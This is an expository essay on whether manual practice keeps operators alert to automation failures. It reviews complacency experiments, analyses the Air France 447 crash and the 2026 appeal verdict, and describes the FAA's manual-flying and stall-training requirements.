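Whether manual practice makes operators better monitors depends on what they practise. They can practise the skill itself, for instance in a simulator with the autopilot off. They can take over the live task for a while during ordinary work and then hand it back to the machine. Or they can work alongside the machine while it makes mistakes and see how it fails. People tend to call all of these practice, and one simulator session can include more than one of them. But skill practice mainly maintains an ability, a live takeover puts operators'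 attention back on the task, and experience of failures gives them a reason to check, so an experiment on one kind of practice is weak evidence about the others.

### Measuring complacency

One way to measure complacency is to give people several tasks at once, automate one of them, and let the automation fail occasionally. The score is the share of failures the person catches. The other way is to record which information the operator looks at and compare it with what he should have looked at. If five readings would confirm or refute a machine's diagnosis and the operator opens three of them before accepting it, he has made 60% of the necessary checks.

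How often operators check the instruments and how well they detect failures can differ. An operator who checks often may still miss a failure because he was looking elsewhere at the wrong moment or didn't understand the reading, while one who hardly checks may catch it by luck. Counting checks is therefore closer to measuring complacency, but it requires a standard for how many checks are enough. For a diagnosis, the standard is fairly clear because engineers know which readings are relevant. When no alarm is sounding, nobody knows exactly how many times a minute an operator should look at the gauges, so researchers usually have to compare one group with another.

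Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, used the first measure and described their results as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. In two experiments, 40 people flew a simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine dealt with system malfunctions, and they had to catch the malfunctions it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

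After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. The constant condition included a consistently poor machine, so unchanging performance may be enough to cause complacency, even when that performance is poor. Deliberately varying a machine's reliability isn't much use as a remedy, since few employers would want its performance to drop every ten minutes.

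They also found that when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. The participants evidently knew what a malfunction looked like. They missed failures when they had other work to do, and training them to recognise malfunctions would not have addressed that problem. Practice might still help indirectly, if it made the steering easy enough to leave more attention for the gauges. But Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, and that experts show it as well as beginners.

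### Taking the task back for ten minutes

The most direct test of a live takeover came three years later, in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996). In three 30-minute sessions, people again steered and managed fuel while automation handled another task, the engine display. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine display for ten minutes and then returned it to the automation. In another group, people took over only if their monitoring up to that point had fallen short of a set standard. In the control groups, the engine display stayed automated throughout.

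All the groups detected few automation failures during their first 40 minutes with the automation. When the automation resumed after the manual block, both groups that had taken over detected significantly more. The researchers selected one of these groups for its poor scores, and some of its improvement may have happened anyway, since people who have just done badly tend to do better next time. But the other group also improved, and everyone in it took over regardless of score.

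This is good evidence that a short period of manual work can improve monitoring soon afterwards, but it is little evidence of how long the improvement lasts. The manual block ended about 50 minutes into a 90-minute experiment, which left only 40 minutes of automated running in which to see a benefit.

The reason for the improvement is also uncertain. People may have stopped regularly checking the engine display, and the ten-minute manual block made them start again. If so, the benefit would probably fade as the automation ran smoothly, much as their attention had faded the first time. The manual block may instead have reminded people what a malfunction looks like, but this is less plausible because the 1993 result showed that people with nothing else to do recognised malfunctions well enough.

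*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) offers a more formal explanation, using a computer simulation made of simple connected units that learn from experience. The simulation reproduces the basic complacency effect, the advantage of variable reliability, and the recovery after operators get the task back, so a single learning process could account for all three. However, these findings were already known, so reproducing them is not further evidence that takeovers work.

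Timing may also matter. In a follow-up to the 1996 experiment, 24 pilots flew a 60-minute simulation in which the first and last 20 minutes were busy and the middle was quiet. Eight of them took over the engine display for ten minutes in the quiet phase and had an automatic altitude hold in the busy phases. Another eight took over the display when they were busy and had the altitude hold when it was quiet. The remaining eight never took over and had no altitude hold. Pilots who took over during the quiet phase detected significantly more automation failures than the rest, and they were still ahead in the last 20 minutes, when the engine display was automatic again. Pilots who took over at busy times did no better than those who never took over.

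In those last 20 minutes, the successful pilots also had the altitude hold, so they had less steering to do than the pilots in the other groups. That alone might have freed them to watch the engine display. The result still gives an employer some reason to schedule takeovers for quiet periods, but it doesn't support expecting much benefit from adding manual work to busy periods.

Attempts to repeat the effect have provided limited evidence. *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance* describes an experiment with 60 people on two versions of the flight simulation and two kinds of screen. All four groups returned to manual control for a block, so the experiment can compare the software and the screens, but not monitoring with and without manual practice. Another experiment did include that comparison, with 80 students who worked for 90 minutes, some with two manual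 sessions and some with automation throughout. On both schedules, students looked at the automated task more when the automation never worked than when it always did, so the manual sessions evidently didn't eliminate that difference.

In experiments with similar simulations, an operator's workload stayed higher for a while after a switch between manual and automatic control. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army report by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), examines how such switches affect workload, trust and situational awareness (the operator's grasp of what is going on).

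People who alternate between manual and automated work may also get worse at the manual work. The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study did both, and their unaided detection still fell, though perhaps for other reasons.

### Seeing the machine fail

In the takeover experiments, people did the machine's work, whereas Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let people see the machine make mistakes in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008). They had 24 engineering students run a simulated life support system that kept a spacecraft cabin's oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits, and later excluded one student for not following instructions. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, gave a diagnosis and recommended a repair. Students could also check the system themselves by clicking to reveal a reading for ten seconds, which let the researchers record every check.

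On the first day, the students spent four hours practising how to find and manage faults by hand. On the second, they learned to use the aid. The researchers told them all that it might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid then worked perfectly throughout training. For the others, it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled most of them correctly, but it missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

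| Measure | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute with no alarm showing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |

Students who had experienced missed alarms in training were much more likely to catch the first fault that came without an alarm. The groups had only about a dozen people each, so the percentages are imprecise, but the difference was statistically significant. By the second such fault, the students who had received only a warning had nearly caught up. One missed alarm during the test seems to have taught them what the others had learned in training. In many jobs this would be too late, because the first missed alarm may lead to an accident.

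The training made no difference to how students handled the aid's diagnoses. Before accepting one, they opened on average 60% of the readings they needed to verify it, with no significant difference between the groups. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of students ordered the wrong repair, and the rate was about the same in each group. Students who caught the mistake had opened 89% of the relevant readings during the earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed the wrong advice.

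An experiment that Manzey, Bahner and Hueper reported in 2006 had the reverse design, and Bahner and colleagues compare the two. In the earlier experiment, the aid gave false diagnoses during training. People who saw them later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard that failures might occur, but they did no more checking when the aid gave no alert. So people learned to distrust the function they had seen fail. This is sensible, since a machine can be good at detecting faults and bad at diagnosing them. An employer who wants operators to check everything therefore has to let them see each important function fail, and has to know in advance which functions can fail.

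Neither experiment supports relying on a warning. Everyone heard that the aid could be wrong, but most students who received only this warning were still unprepared for the first missed alarm. The 2010 review concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which it finds in teams as well as individuals. This doesn't really conflict with the experiments, because training can reduce the bias without preventing it. In the life support simulation, even the students with the relevant training overlooked some faults.

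### What practising the skill adds

The life support experiment also offers some evidence on plain skill practice, although the researchers did not design it to test this. Every student had spent four hours finding faults by hand in the previous session. Most of those without experience of missed alarms overlooked the first silent fault anyway, and about three quarters of all the students followed a wrong diagnosis that they had the means to refute. No group skipped the manual session, so we can't tell whether the results would have been even worse without it. But the practice was recent and much longer than most refresher sessions, and the students still didn't check enough.

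Manual practice also usually prepares people for losing the automation rather than for catching its errors. In a similar process control simulation, experimenters gave people several trials with a perfect aid and then, without warning, either removed it or had it give a wrong answer. Losing the aid made people slower and somewhat less accurate, but the wrong answer reduced their accuracy far more. A pilot who switches off the autopilot and flies by hand practises flying without it, but gets no practice at noticing when an autopilot that appears to be working has put the aircraft in the wrong place.

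Even while people are controlling a system by hand, they don't always notice failures better than when they are monitoring automation. In one tracking experiment, people detected changes in the system faster by hand than when watching an autopilot, though slightly less accurately. The researchers thought the feel of the controls gave them extra information. But when 15 professional pilots landed a simulator in zero visibility, they took longer to notice a failure in an axis (such as pitch or roll) that they were controlling by hand than in one the autopilot was controlling, and the only failures they missed altogether were in axes they were controlling by hand. Casner's pilots let their minds wander less when they flew by hand, but a pilot who is concentrating on flying may still not notice a fault.

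Skill practice probably helps monitors make sense of what they see. About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it, but ordered the wrong repair anyway. Perhaps they only glanced at the readings or trusted the aid over what they saw, in which case more practice wouldn't have helped. But some of them may not have known the system well enough to see that the readings contradicted the diagnosis. This was only three or four people, so the experiment can't settle the question, but it suggests that an operator needs both the habit of checking and enough cognitive skill to make the check useful.

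An employer can also try to avoid the problem by changing the job, for example by requiring operators to record their own judgement before they see the machine's answer. Such a rule doesn't depend on operators deciding that a check is worthwhile.

### From the laboratory to a working shift

Most of the people in these experiments were not professionals. The engineering students had never used the life support simulation before, and they had no careers or passengers at risk. The results may therefore exaggerate complacency, since professionals have more reason to take care. But the 2010 review found complacency and automation bias in experts too, so it would be unwise for an employer to assume that experience protects its staff.

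The training periods are also very short. Singh, Tiwari and Singh studied how training affects complacency in 120 non-pilots. They compared 30 minutes of training with 60, and described the 60-minute training as long. A professional may spend thousands of hours with the same system, which gives him far more time to learn how it fails but also to stop expecting failures.

Complacency doesn't appear in every laboratory task either. In a simulated air traffic control task, researchers expected that a computer that flagged possible conflicts between aircraft would make people less alert and worse at detecting the conflicts it missed, but their results did not support this.

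The biggest difference between these experiments and real work is how often the machines fail. In the life support test, the aid failed on three of 14 faults in under two hours. Few people would install a warning system or an autopilot that failed that often. Experimenters need frequent failures because they can't wait years for one, but this probably makes the problem look milder than it is. If people stop checking a machine that fails several times in an afternoon, they are likely to check even less when it hasn't failed for ten years.

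Frequent failures may also make the remedy look stronger. An operator who judged an alarm purely by its record would expect it to miss 20% of faults after training in which it missed two out of ten. If it then caught the next 190, its record would be two misses in 200, or 1%, and he would have little reason to keep checking it as he did on the first day. Real people don't calculate like this, and they may remember one frightening failure for years. But the students worked for only 100 minutes after their training, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the effect would last through a long run of success.

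The ten-minute takeover improved monitoring of the same task, in the same experiment, over the next 40 minutes at most. A simulator session every few months is a different treatment, and the 1996 experiment is no evidence that it would keep operators watchful between sessions. Bainbridge's suggestion of a short period of hands-on control in each shift is much closer to what the experimenters did, but a plant that adopted it would still have to find out whether ten minutes is enough for an eight-hour shift.

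## Air France 447 and what its crew had to do by hand

On 1 June 2009, the autopilot of an Air France Airbus A330 disconnected over the Atlantic, and the two copilots at the controls had to fly by hand. They stalled the aircraft within about a minute. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board. Strauch used the accident to illustrate Bainbridge's argument, and it broadly fits, because the automation stopped and the copilots could not fly the aircraft safely without it. But the copilots needed several abilities, and regular hand-flying would have kept up only some of them.

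The main source is the *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, the French authority that investigates air accidents to prevent more of them rather than to assign blame. The investigators waited almost two years for the flight recorders, which lay with the wreckage 3,900 metres underwater.

### From iced probes to a stall

The flight left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with three pilots so they could take turns resting. Shortly after 2:00 (all times are UTC), the captain left the cockpit. The copilot in the right seat, who was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours, was the pilot flying. The copilot in the left seat, who was 37 and had 6,547 hours, was monitoring him. It was night, and the aircraft was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet, in cloud and light turbulence.

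An airliner's computers calculate its speed using pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. The A330 has three heated probes, but ice crystals probably collected in the probes faster than the heaters could melt them. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected because the computers no longer had consistent speeds, and the automatic thrust disconnected soon after.

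The false speed readings also changed the flight-control law, the rules by which the computers turn a pilot's sidestick inputs into movements of the wing and tail surfaces. Under normal law, the computers prevent a stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. Flight 447 switched to alternate law, which lacks this protection and makes the aircraft roll more directly in response to the stick.

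A wing stalls and loses lift when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. This can happen with the nose up and the engines at full power. In cruise, the normal angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the one that sets off the stall warning, according to the BEA.

As the autopilot disconnected, a gust rolled the aircraft to the right. The pilot flying said he had the controls and moved the stick almost fully from side to side. He also pulled it back, which raised the nose to 11 degrees in ten seconds, and the stall warning sounded briefly. At 2:10:16 the monitoring pilot said they had lost the speeds. He read out messages from the central warning screen in no clear order, noticed that they were climbing, and told his colleague several times to go down. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

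By 2:10:47 the situation had improved. The nose was just over 6 degrees up, the wings were under control, and the left-hand speed display had been correct again for about ten seconds. At 2:10:51 the stall warning started again and sounded for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applied full thrust and pulled the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet with an angle of attack of 16 degrees, then began to fall. Meanwhile, the stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail, moved automatically to a steep nose-up setting and stayed there.

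About fifteen seconds into that warning, all three speed displays showed 185 knots. The fault that had started the emergency was over, but the pilot flying kept pulling back on his sidestick.

The captain returned at about 2:11:42. By then the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet per minute, and the angle of attack was above 40 degrees. None of the three pilots ever mentioned a stall. The recording ended at 2:14:28 with the nose still 16 degrees up.

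The investigators simulated the first 50 seconds without the pilot's inputs. The aircraft would have kept rolling gradually, but its pitch and altitude would hardly have changed. So at the start, the pilot only had to level the wings with small movements and leave the nose where it was.

### What the pilots had practised

The crew needed to fly steadily by hand at high altitude, recognise that the airspeed readings were unreliable, recognise the stall, and work as a pair. Their preparation differed for each task.

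The copilots of Air France 447 had very little practice in flying by hand at high altitude. The BEA partly blamed the pilot's excessive first movements on crews' lack of practical training at such heights and in unfamiliar control laws. Both copilots had flown in alternate law in a simulator during their original training on the smaller A320, in 1998 and 2004. Ordinary work gave them few chances to practise. In the previous six months, the pilot flying had logged 368 hours but only 16 landings, and the other copilot 204 hours and nine landings. The other copilot had taken the controls on the outward flight to Rio because he needed recent experience to keep his qualification, but this didn't require him to fly by hand in cruise. There is no sign that these pilots had ever properly acquired the skill, so it may be wrong to say that they had lost it.

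Air France had some warning that its pilots' manual flying could be weak. After an accident in Toronto in 2005, an internal commission reviewed the airline's safety events since 1985 and found that its long-haul pilots, or those it had trained from scratch, sometimes had weak flying skills. But it ranked poor awareness of the situation, decisions and teamwork well above weak flying as causes.

On paper, they were better prepared for unreliable airspeed. At a given weight and height, a given pitch and thrust produce a roughly predictable speed, so a pilot who sets them can fly safely without a speed reading. The procedure was to turn off the autopilot, flight director and automatic thrust, set values from memory (in cruise, 5 degrees of pitch), and then look up more exact ones. All three pilots had practised this in a simulator within the previous fifteen months, the pilot flying only four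 months before the accident, but the exercise was not much like what happened to them.

| | Simulator exercise | Flight 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of flight | Climb shortly after take-off | Cruise at 35,000 feet |
| Control law | Normal | Alternate |
| Warnings | None | Autopilot alarm, stall warning, a series of screen messages |
| Surprise | Little or none, according to Air France pilots | Considerable |

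The exercise required pilots to notice that the displayed speed was inconsistent with their pitch and thrust, with no alarm to help or distract them. On the real flight, so many alarms went off that the monitoring pilot spent his time reading out the messages, none of which indicated that the airspeed was unreliable. The rule for using the procedure was also confusing. Pilots were to set the memorised values only if the fault dangerously affected the flight, and Airbus had told Air France in 2008 that it did not do so in cruise.

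Stall training was older and more limited. Pilots saw the stall warning demonstrated at low altitude during their initial A320 course, but not again in the later A330 course or recurrent training. One copilot had therefore gone nearly five years without this training and the other more than ten, far longer than almost any gap in the experiments on skill decay. They had also learned to expect to lose very little height when recovering. That is reasonable near the ground, where the engines have plenty of power to spare, but by the time Flight 447 was near the top of its climb, only a descent could have saved it. An Airbus training manual described practice in recovering from unusual attitudes as superfluous because the flight-control protections would prevent such attitudes.

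The pilots had taken the standard teamwork courses, but no regulation required special training for two copilots flying without a captain. The captain had only implied his choice of relief, by asking the less experienced copilot whether he was qualified before the other copilot had woken up. Once the autopilot disconnected, the monitoring pilot effectively took the lead, although nobody had said so. The pilot flying never said what pitch or altitude he was aiming for, and the monitoring pilot told him to descend but gave no figure. At 2:11:37 the monitoring pilot took over the controls, and the pilot flying took them back almost at once without a word.

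### Poor handling, misdiagnosis and cockpit design

The investigators asked whether another crew would have done the same. They had some evidence from studying 13 earlier cases in which an A330 or the similar A340 lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. None of those crews appeared to have followed the unreliable airspeed procedure either, yet all 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits. Apart from some deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, and every crew got the autopilot back.

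The best evidence that handling mattered is that other crews also failed to apply the procedure but landed safely, so missing it wasn't enough to cause the accident. Those pilots held a normal cruising pitch or descended a little, which is basic hand-flying. But nobody compared how much manual practice they and the Air France copilots had had, so the cases don't show that practice made the difference.

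The crew's response to the stall warning seems to have contributed more to the loss of Flight 447 than their clumsy movements before it. In 2003, the pilots of an A330 flown by TAM, a Brazilian airline, reacted to iced probes at 36,000 feet by pulling back hard on the controls, sometimes both at once, and the nose reached 13 degrees up. Their flying was at least as rough as that on Flight 447. The stall warning sounded several times, but each time they pushed the nose down firmly, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet. In five of the 13 other cases, the crew also deliberately descended after a stall warning.

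The pilot's recorded side-to-side stick movements look like the overcorrection that Bainbridge expected from an operator without recent practice, and the BEA attributed them to surprise and an unfamiliar control law. They settled down within about 40 seconds, but he kept pulling back on the stick, and clumsiness alone would not make a pilot err in the same direction for so long. The investigators found the first pull fairly easy to understand but could only list possible reasons why he kept pulling, such as attention fixed on the roll or a wish to climb out of the cloud, which he had talked about earlier.

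He may also have thought they were flying too fast. The warning screen displayed a maximum speed but no minimum. The shaking that comes before a stall can feel like the shaking pilots learn to associate with excessive speed, and an arrow on his display briefly indicated that the aircraft was accelerating. Fifty-one seconds after the long stall warning began, he said he had the impression that they "have speed", then cut the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. Pulling the nose up made sense if he believed they were going too fast. Airbus had warned airlines at a conference in December 2008 that pilots could confuse the two kinds of shaking, but had not told them that the high-speed kind does not occur on its fly-by-wire aircraft.

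The pilots may instead have failed to notice the stall warning, or may have dismissed it. Another alarm had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning began. Almost all the crews who heard a stall warning in the earlier incidents thought it surprising and irrelevant. Even so, several of them descended, and most of the pilots in Casner's airspeed test lowered the nose at the first warning. All these accounts of what the Air France copilots thought are inferences from a few words and the position of the controls, and the BEA did not choose between them.

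To the extent that the crew's problem was misdiagnosis, ordinary hand-flying practice would have helped little. A pilot who flies every approach by hand in good weather becomes steadier on the controls, but he doesn't have to decide whether to believe a stall warning. He would need to practise that decision, preferably without knowing that the warning was coming. Surprise is difficult to arrange. Airbus and Air France managers told the investigators that trainees soon learn the scenarios and prepare for them.

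Some of the crew's difficulties came from the design of the cockpit, and the strangest involved the stall warning. Below 60 knots the airflow is too slow for reliable angle-of-attack readings, so the computers reject them. As a result, the warning stopped when the aircraft was most deeply stalled. When the pilot flying finally pushed the nose down, at about 2:12:17, the readings became valid and the warning started again. He could easily have concluded that pushing was a mistake. But the warning had earlier sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and this flaw can't explain why the crew ignored it then. The flaw probably did more to mislead the captain, who came in just as the warning stopped.

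The sidesticks are not linked, so when one pilot pulls back, the other's stick doesn't move. The monitoring pilot could tell from his instruments that they were climbing, but he couldn't easily see that his colleague was still pulling back, especially in the dark. More hand-flying practice for each pilot separately would not have changed this. Joint practice might help if the monitoring pilot had to call out the pitch and take over when it was wrong.

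The design argument comes closest to supporting manual practice in the case of the flight director. Its bars vanished when the airspeed readings failed and came back whenever two readings agreed. From 2:10:47 they directed the pilot to keep the nose up for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute, which the aircraft could no longer sustain. The BEA thought he probably tried to follow them, perhaps believing that they would hold his cruising altitude. Under the procedure, he would have switched them off. Pilots who regularly fly on raw data have to set the pitch themselves, and they might find it easier to disregard the bars. Pilots who practise only with the flight director on, like most of those in Casner's study, would be rehearsing the habit of following the bars, which may have done the harm here.

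The BEA made 41 recommendations, on subjects from search and rescue to cockpit design. It asked the European Aviation Safety Agency to require regular exercises in flying by hand through the approach to a stall and the recovery, including at high altitude. This is much narrower than telling pilots to fly by hand more often, and it fits the evidence better. However, simulators could reproduce only the first shaking before a stall, because they lacked data on how the aircraft behaves in a full one. Pilots could therefore practise the response the crew needed at 2:10:51, but not the recovery they would have needed a minute later. The investigators thought only an exceptionally determined crew could perhaps have managed that recovery.

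### The judgments of 2023 and 2026

The French courts' decision on whether Air France and Airbus were guilty of involuntary manslaughter depended heavily on what the companies had known about the probes. Airbus had recommended a newer model in September 2007. Air France had not yet had the problem on its long-haul aircraft and decided to replace old probes only when they failed. Between May 2008 and March 2009, its A330 and A340 crews reported nine cases of unreliable airspeed in cruise, seven of them with a stall warning. The airline found six more cases in its records after the accident.

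Air France asked Airbus for a solution several times. Airbus first replied that the newer probe was unlikely to do better in ice crystals, then reported in April 2009 that it appeared to do much better. The airline decided to replace the probes on its whole long-haul fleet. The first batch arrived six days before the accident, and Flight 447 still had the old probes. In the meantime, Air France had concluded that the incidents posed no immediate danger. The note it sent its pilots about the incidents in November 2008 did not repeat the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

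In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus. It found that they had made mistakes, but that nobody could prove the mistakes caused the crash. The prosecutors had asked the court to drop the charges, but they then appealed, according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*. After an eight-week trial in late 2025, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies on 21 May 2026 and fined each of them 225,000 euros, the maximum.

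The appeal court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible". The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. She called the crash "a disaster waiting to happen" and said the companies could have avoided it if they had grasped how serious the probe failures were. *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Air France was accused of not training crews for iced probes despite the known risk. Airbus was accused of doing too little to warn airlines urgently about the probes and to make sure crews were suitably trained.

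The BEA, which investigated the crash, described in detail how the pilots' training differed from the emergency, but its job was not to assign guilt. The court had to decide whether Airbus and Air France should have acted on what they knew. Their conclusions are therefore easier to reconcile than Reuters' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* suggests when it describes a gulf between the court's broad view of the causes and an investigation that concentrated on the pilots. Neither the BEA nor the court needed to find that the pilots would have coped if they had flown by hand more often. The training at issue in court was for a specific, known failure at high altitude, so the conviction is a poor argument for a general rule requiring manual flying.

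Both companies deny criminal liability. On the day of the verdict, they said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court, which rules on points of law. A lawyer for the families told Reuters that a second full retrial is possible if the court finds fault with the judgment.

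## What aviation regulators require and what they only recommend

The BEA made its request for regular stall exercises to European regulators. In the United States, another accident had already led Congress to order something similar, and American airlines must now have their pilots fly a set of exercises by hand in a simulator. The American and European regulators both encourage hand-flying on ordinary passenger flights, but neither sets a minimum amount.

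### The simulator exercises that American airlines must provide

On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407 was approaching Buffalo, New York, when it lost speed without either pilot noticing. The stick shaker, which shakes the control column to warn of an approaching stall, went off. The captain pulled the column back when he should have pushed it forward, and the aircraft stalled and crashed into a house. The accident killed 50 people, according to Safety+Health's *Rule increases training requirements for commercial pilots*.

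The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, found that the probable cause was the captain's wrong response to the warning, and that both pilots' failure to monitor the airspeed contributed. Skill decay is again a doubtful explanation, because the captain had shown weaknesses in basic aircraft control in several evaluations over three years and may never have been good at it.

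In August 2010, Congress ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, to make airlines train pilots to avoid and recover from stalls and upsets. In an upset, the aircraft unintentionally exceeds the attitudes or speeds of normal flight. The FAA had proposed a complete overhaul of airline training a month before the 2009 Colgan crash. Its final rule, *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013), adopted only part of that overhaul, mainly training for rare but very dangerous events, because finishing the rest would have taken too long. The rule took effect on 12 March 2014 and gave airlines five years to comply with most of the training provisions, so the deadline fell ten years after the crash.

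Section 121.423, in *Pilots* from the eCFR (the US government's online edition of federal regulations), currently lists six exercises. Pilots must do them in a high-grade full flight simulator, Level C or better.

| Exercise | Maximum interval | What the pilot practises |
|---|---|---|
| Slow flight | 24 months | Handling the aircraft at speeds just above the stall warning |
| Loss of reliable airspeed | 24 months | Flying mainly by pitch and power |
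| Instrument departure and arrival | 24 months | Flying these phases without the autopilot |
| Upset recovery | 24 months | Returning to normal flight from an upset |
| Full stall, and stick pusher if fitted | 24 months | Recovering, with an instructor's guidance |
| Bounced landing | 36 months | Recovering after a bad touchdown |

A stick pusher is a device that pushes the control column forward automatically to prevent or end a stall.

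Airlines already had to train and test pilots on departures and arrivals, but pilots could leave the autopilot on. The FAA now wanted them to fly these phases by hand, partly to maintain their handling skills and partly to keep them "engaged in the operation of the aircraft". The rule is better suited to the first purpose, since nobody has shown that a simulator session every two years would make pilots more attentive between sessions.

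The FAA's draft guidance for the slow flight exercise would have had pilots fly below the speed that sets off the stall warning, with the warning sounding. The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, objected that this could desensitise pilots to the warning. The FAA agreed and raised the target speed. This looks like the right decision, given how the Air France crew responded to their stall warning.

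The FAA described training for loss of airspeed in which other systems fail one after another because they depend on the airspeed reading. Such training would be closer to what happened on Flight 447 than the calmer exercise its pilots had practised. But the regulation requires only a "manually controlled loss of reliable airspeed", so the content of the exercise depends largely on how the airline designs it and what its FAA inspectors will approve.

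The FAA had also planned to test pilots on upset recovery. The airline Atlas Air replied that testing would not improve pilots' responses and would probably do more harm than good. The FAA dropped the test because so many variables affect a recovery that success is hard to measure. Pilots must still complete the exercise satisfactorily. Without a test, airlines have less evidence of whether the training works, though a fixed test might have encouraged pilots to learn one standard recovery.

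A badly designed exercise can be worse than none. In November 2001, the copilot of American Airlines flight 587 reacted to another aircraft's wake with rudder movements so large that they broke off the vertical stabiliser. The crash killed 265 people. The NTSB found that a simulator exercise in the airline's training programme could have given him an exaggerated idea of what a wake does to an airliner. The rudder system's design also contributed. The 2013 rule therefore requires simulator instructors to learn the limitations of their equipment, because outside normal flight a simulator may rely on engineers' predictions instead of measurements.

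### How the FAA chose the intervals

The FAA chose the 24-month limit to make the training programme coherent, rather than calculating it from a measured rate of skill decay. It had proposed intervals of 9 months for some of the new exercises and 36 months for others, and airlines and unions did not specifically object to either. It then decided that pilots should practise stall and upset recovery together with the handling exercises every 24 months. An advisory committee had recommended upset recovery training at least every 36 months.

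Two years is a long interval compared with those in experiments on skill retention. At Delft, a short refresher was no longer enough after three months. Airline pilots, however, fly regularly between the two-yearly sessions, and they also have recurrent training and checking, every six months for captains and every twelve for copilots. These sessions must include the approach to a stall at least once a year. The longest gaps therefore affect skills that neither ordinary flying nor the more frequent sessions exercise, such as recovery from a full stall.

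The rule also allows for differences between pilots. Airlines must regularly analyse each pilot's training record, and the FAA expects them to do so at least once a year. They must give extra training to pilots with repeated weaknesses and track them until the weaknesses are gone. Relatives of the Colgan victims worried that the tracking would stop once a pilot passed a check, even if he struggled again later. The FAA answered that the next regular analysis would identify him again. This provision may well be more useful than a shorter interval for everyone, because it gives extra practice to pilots like the Colgan captain.

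An airline that can't get enough simulator time may ask the FAA to approve another way of meeting the training's objectives, for up to 12 months at a time, but it has to document the shortage.

Other countries have considered similar requirements. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation standards, discussed a draft circular at a regional meeting (ICAO, 2018). The draft offered national regulators a model with the same manually flown exercises, also in a Level C simulator. It would have airlines provide upset training when pilots first qualify, change aircraft or become captains, and in recurrent training.

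### Encouragement to fly by hand in service

Ten months before it issued the training rule, the FAA sent airlines a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), known as alert 13002. An analysis of flight data, incidents and accidents had found an increase in manual handling errors. The FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when their workload was low and the airspace allowed it. Such alerts are advisory, and airlines may ignore them.

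The advice about workload fits the experiment in which only the pilots who took over a task during a quiet period became better monitors. The restriction on airspace matters more, because it normally keeps pilots from practising in cruise, where the Air France copilots had to take over. Above 29,000 feet, airliners may fly with as little as 1,000 feet between them vertically, down from 2,000, and airlines require the autopilot to hold altitude. Pilots can practise only lower down, where the air is denser and the aircraft handles differently. More hand-flying in service would therefore do little to improve their handling at high altitude, which they have to practise in a simulator.

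Three years later, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reviewed what airlines had done. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reported that senior FAA officials thought pilots used automation 90% of the time, but that no industry-wide analysis had confirmed the figure. If it is right, a crew that flies 60 hours a month flies by hand for about six hours, or about three per pilot, though long-haul pilots probably get much less.

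The auditors visited nine airlines, chosen at random from 81, and examined 19 of their simulator training plans.

| What the auditors looked for | How many had it |
|---|---|
| Analysis of how much pilots used the autopilot | 2 of 9 airlines |
| A policy discouraging hand-flying in normal conditions | 2 of 9 airlines |
| A stated amount of simulator time for manual flying | 0 of 9 airlines |
| Specific mention of monitoring by pilots | 5 of 19 training plans |

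Two of the nine airlines discouraged hand-flying, but the sample is too small for a precise estimate, and the share across the industry could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 60%. One airline told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. This resembles the FAA's own advice, but the airline's managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely or never flew in such environments, so in practice the policy almost ruled out hand-flying.

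Checks could also miss a loss of skill. A pilot who conducted evaluations on the FAA's behalf said most candidates "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can", to reduce the chance of a graded mistake. Training had to cover take-offs, landings and emergencies, but the requirements allowed various levels of automation. One airline emphasised hand-flying for copilots, while another encouraged its crews to use full automation in the simulator.

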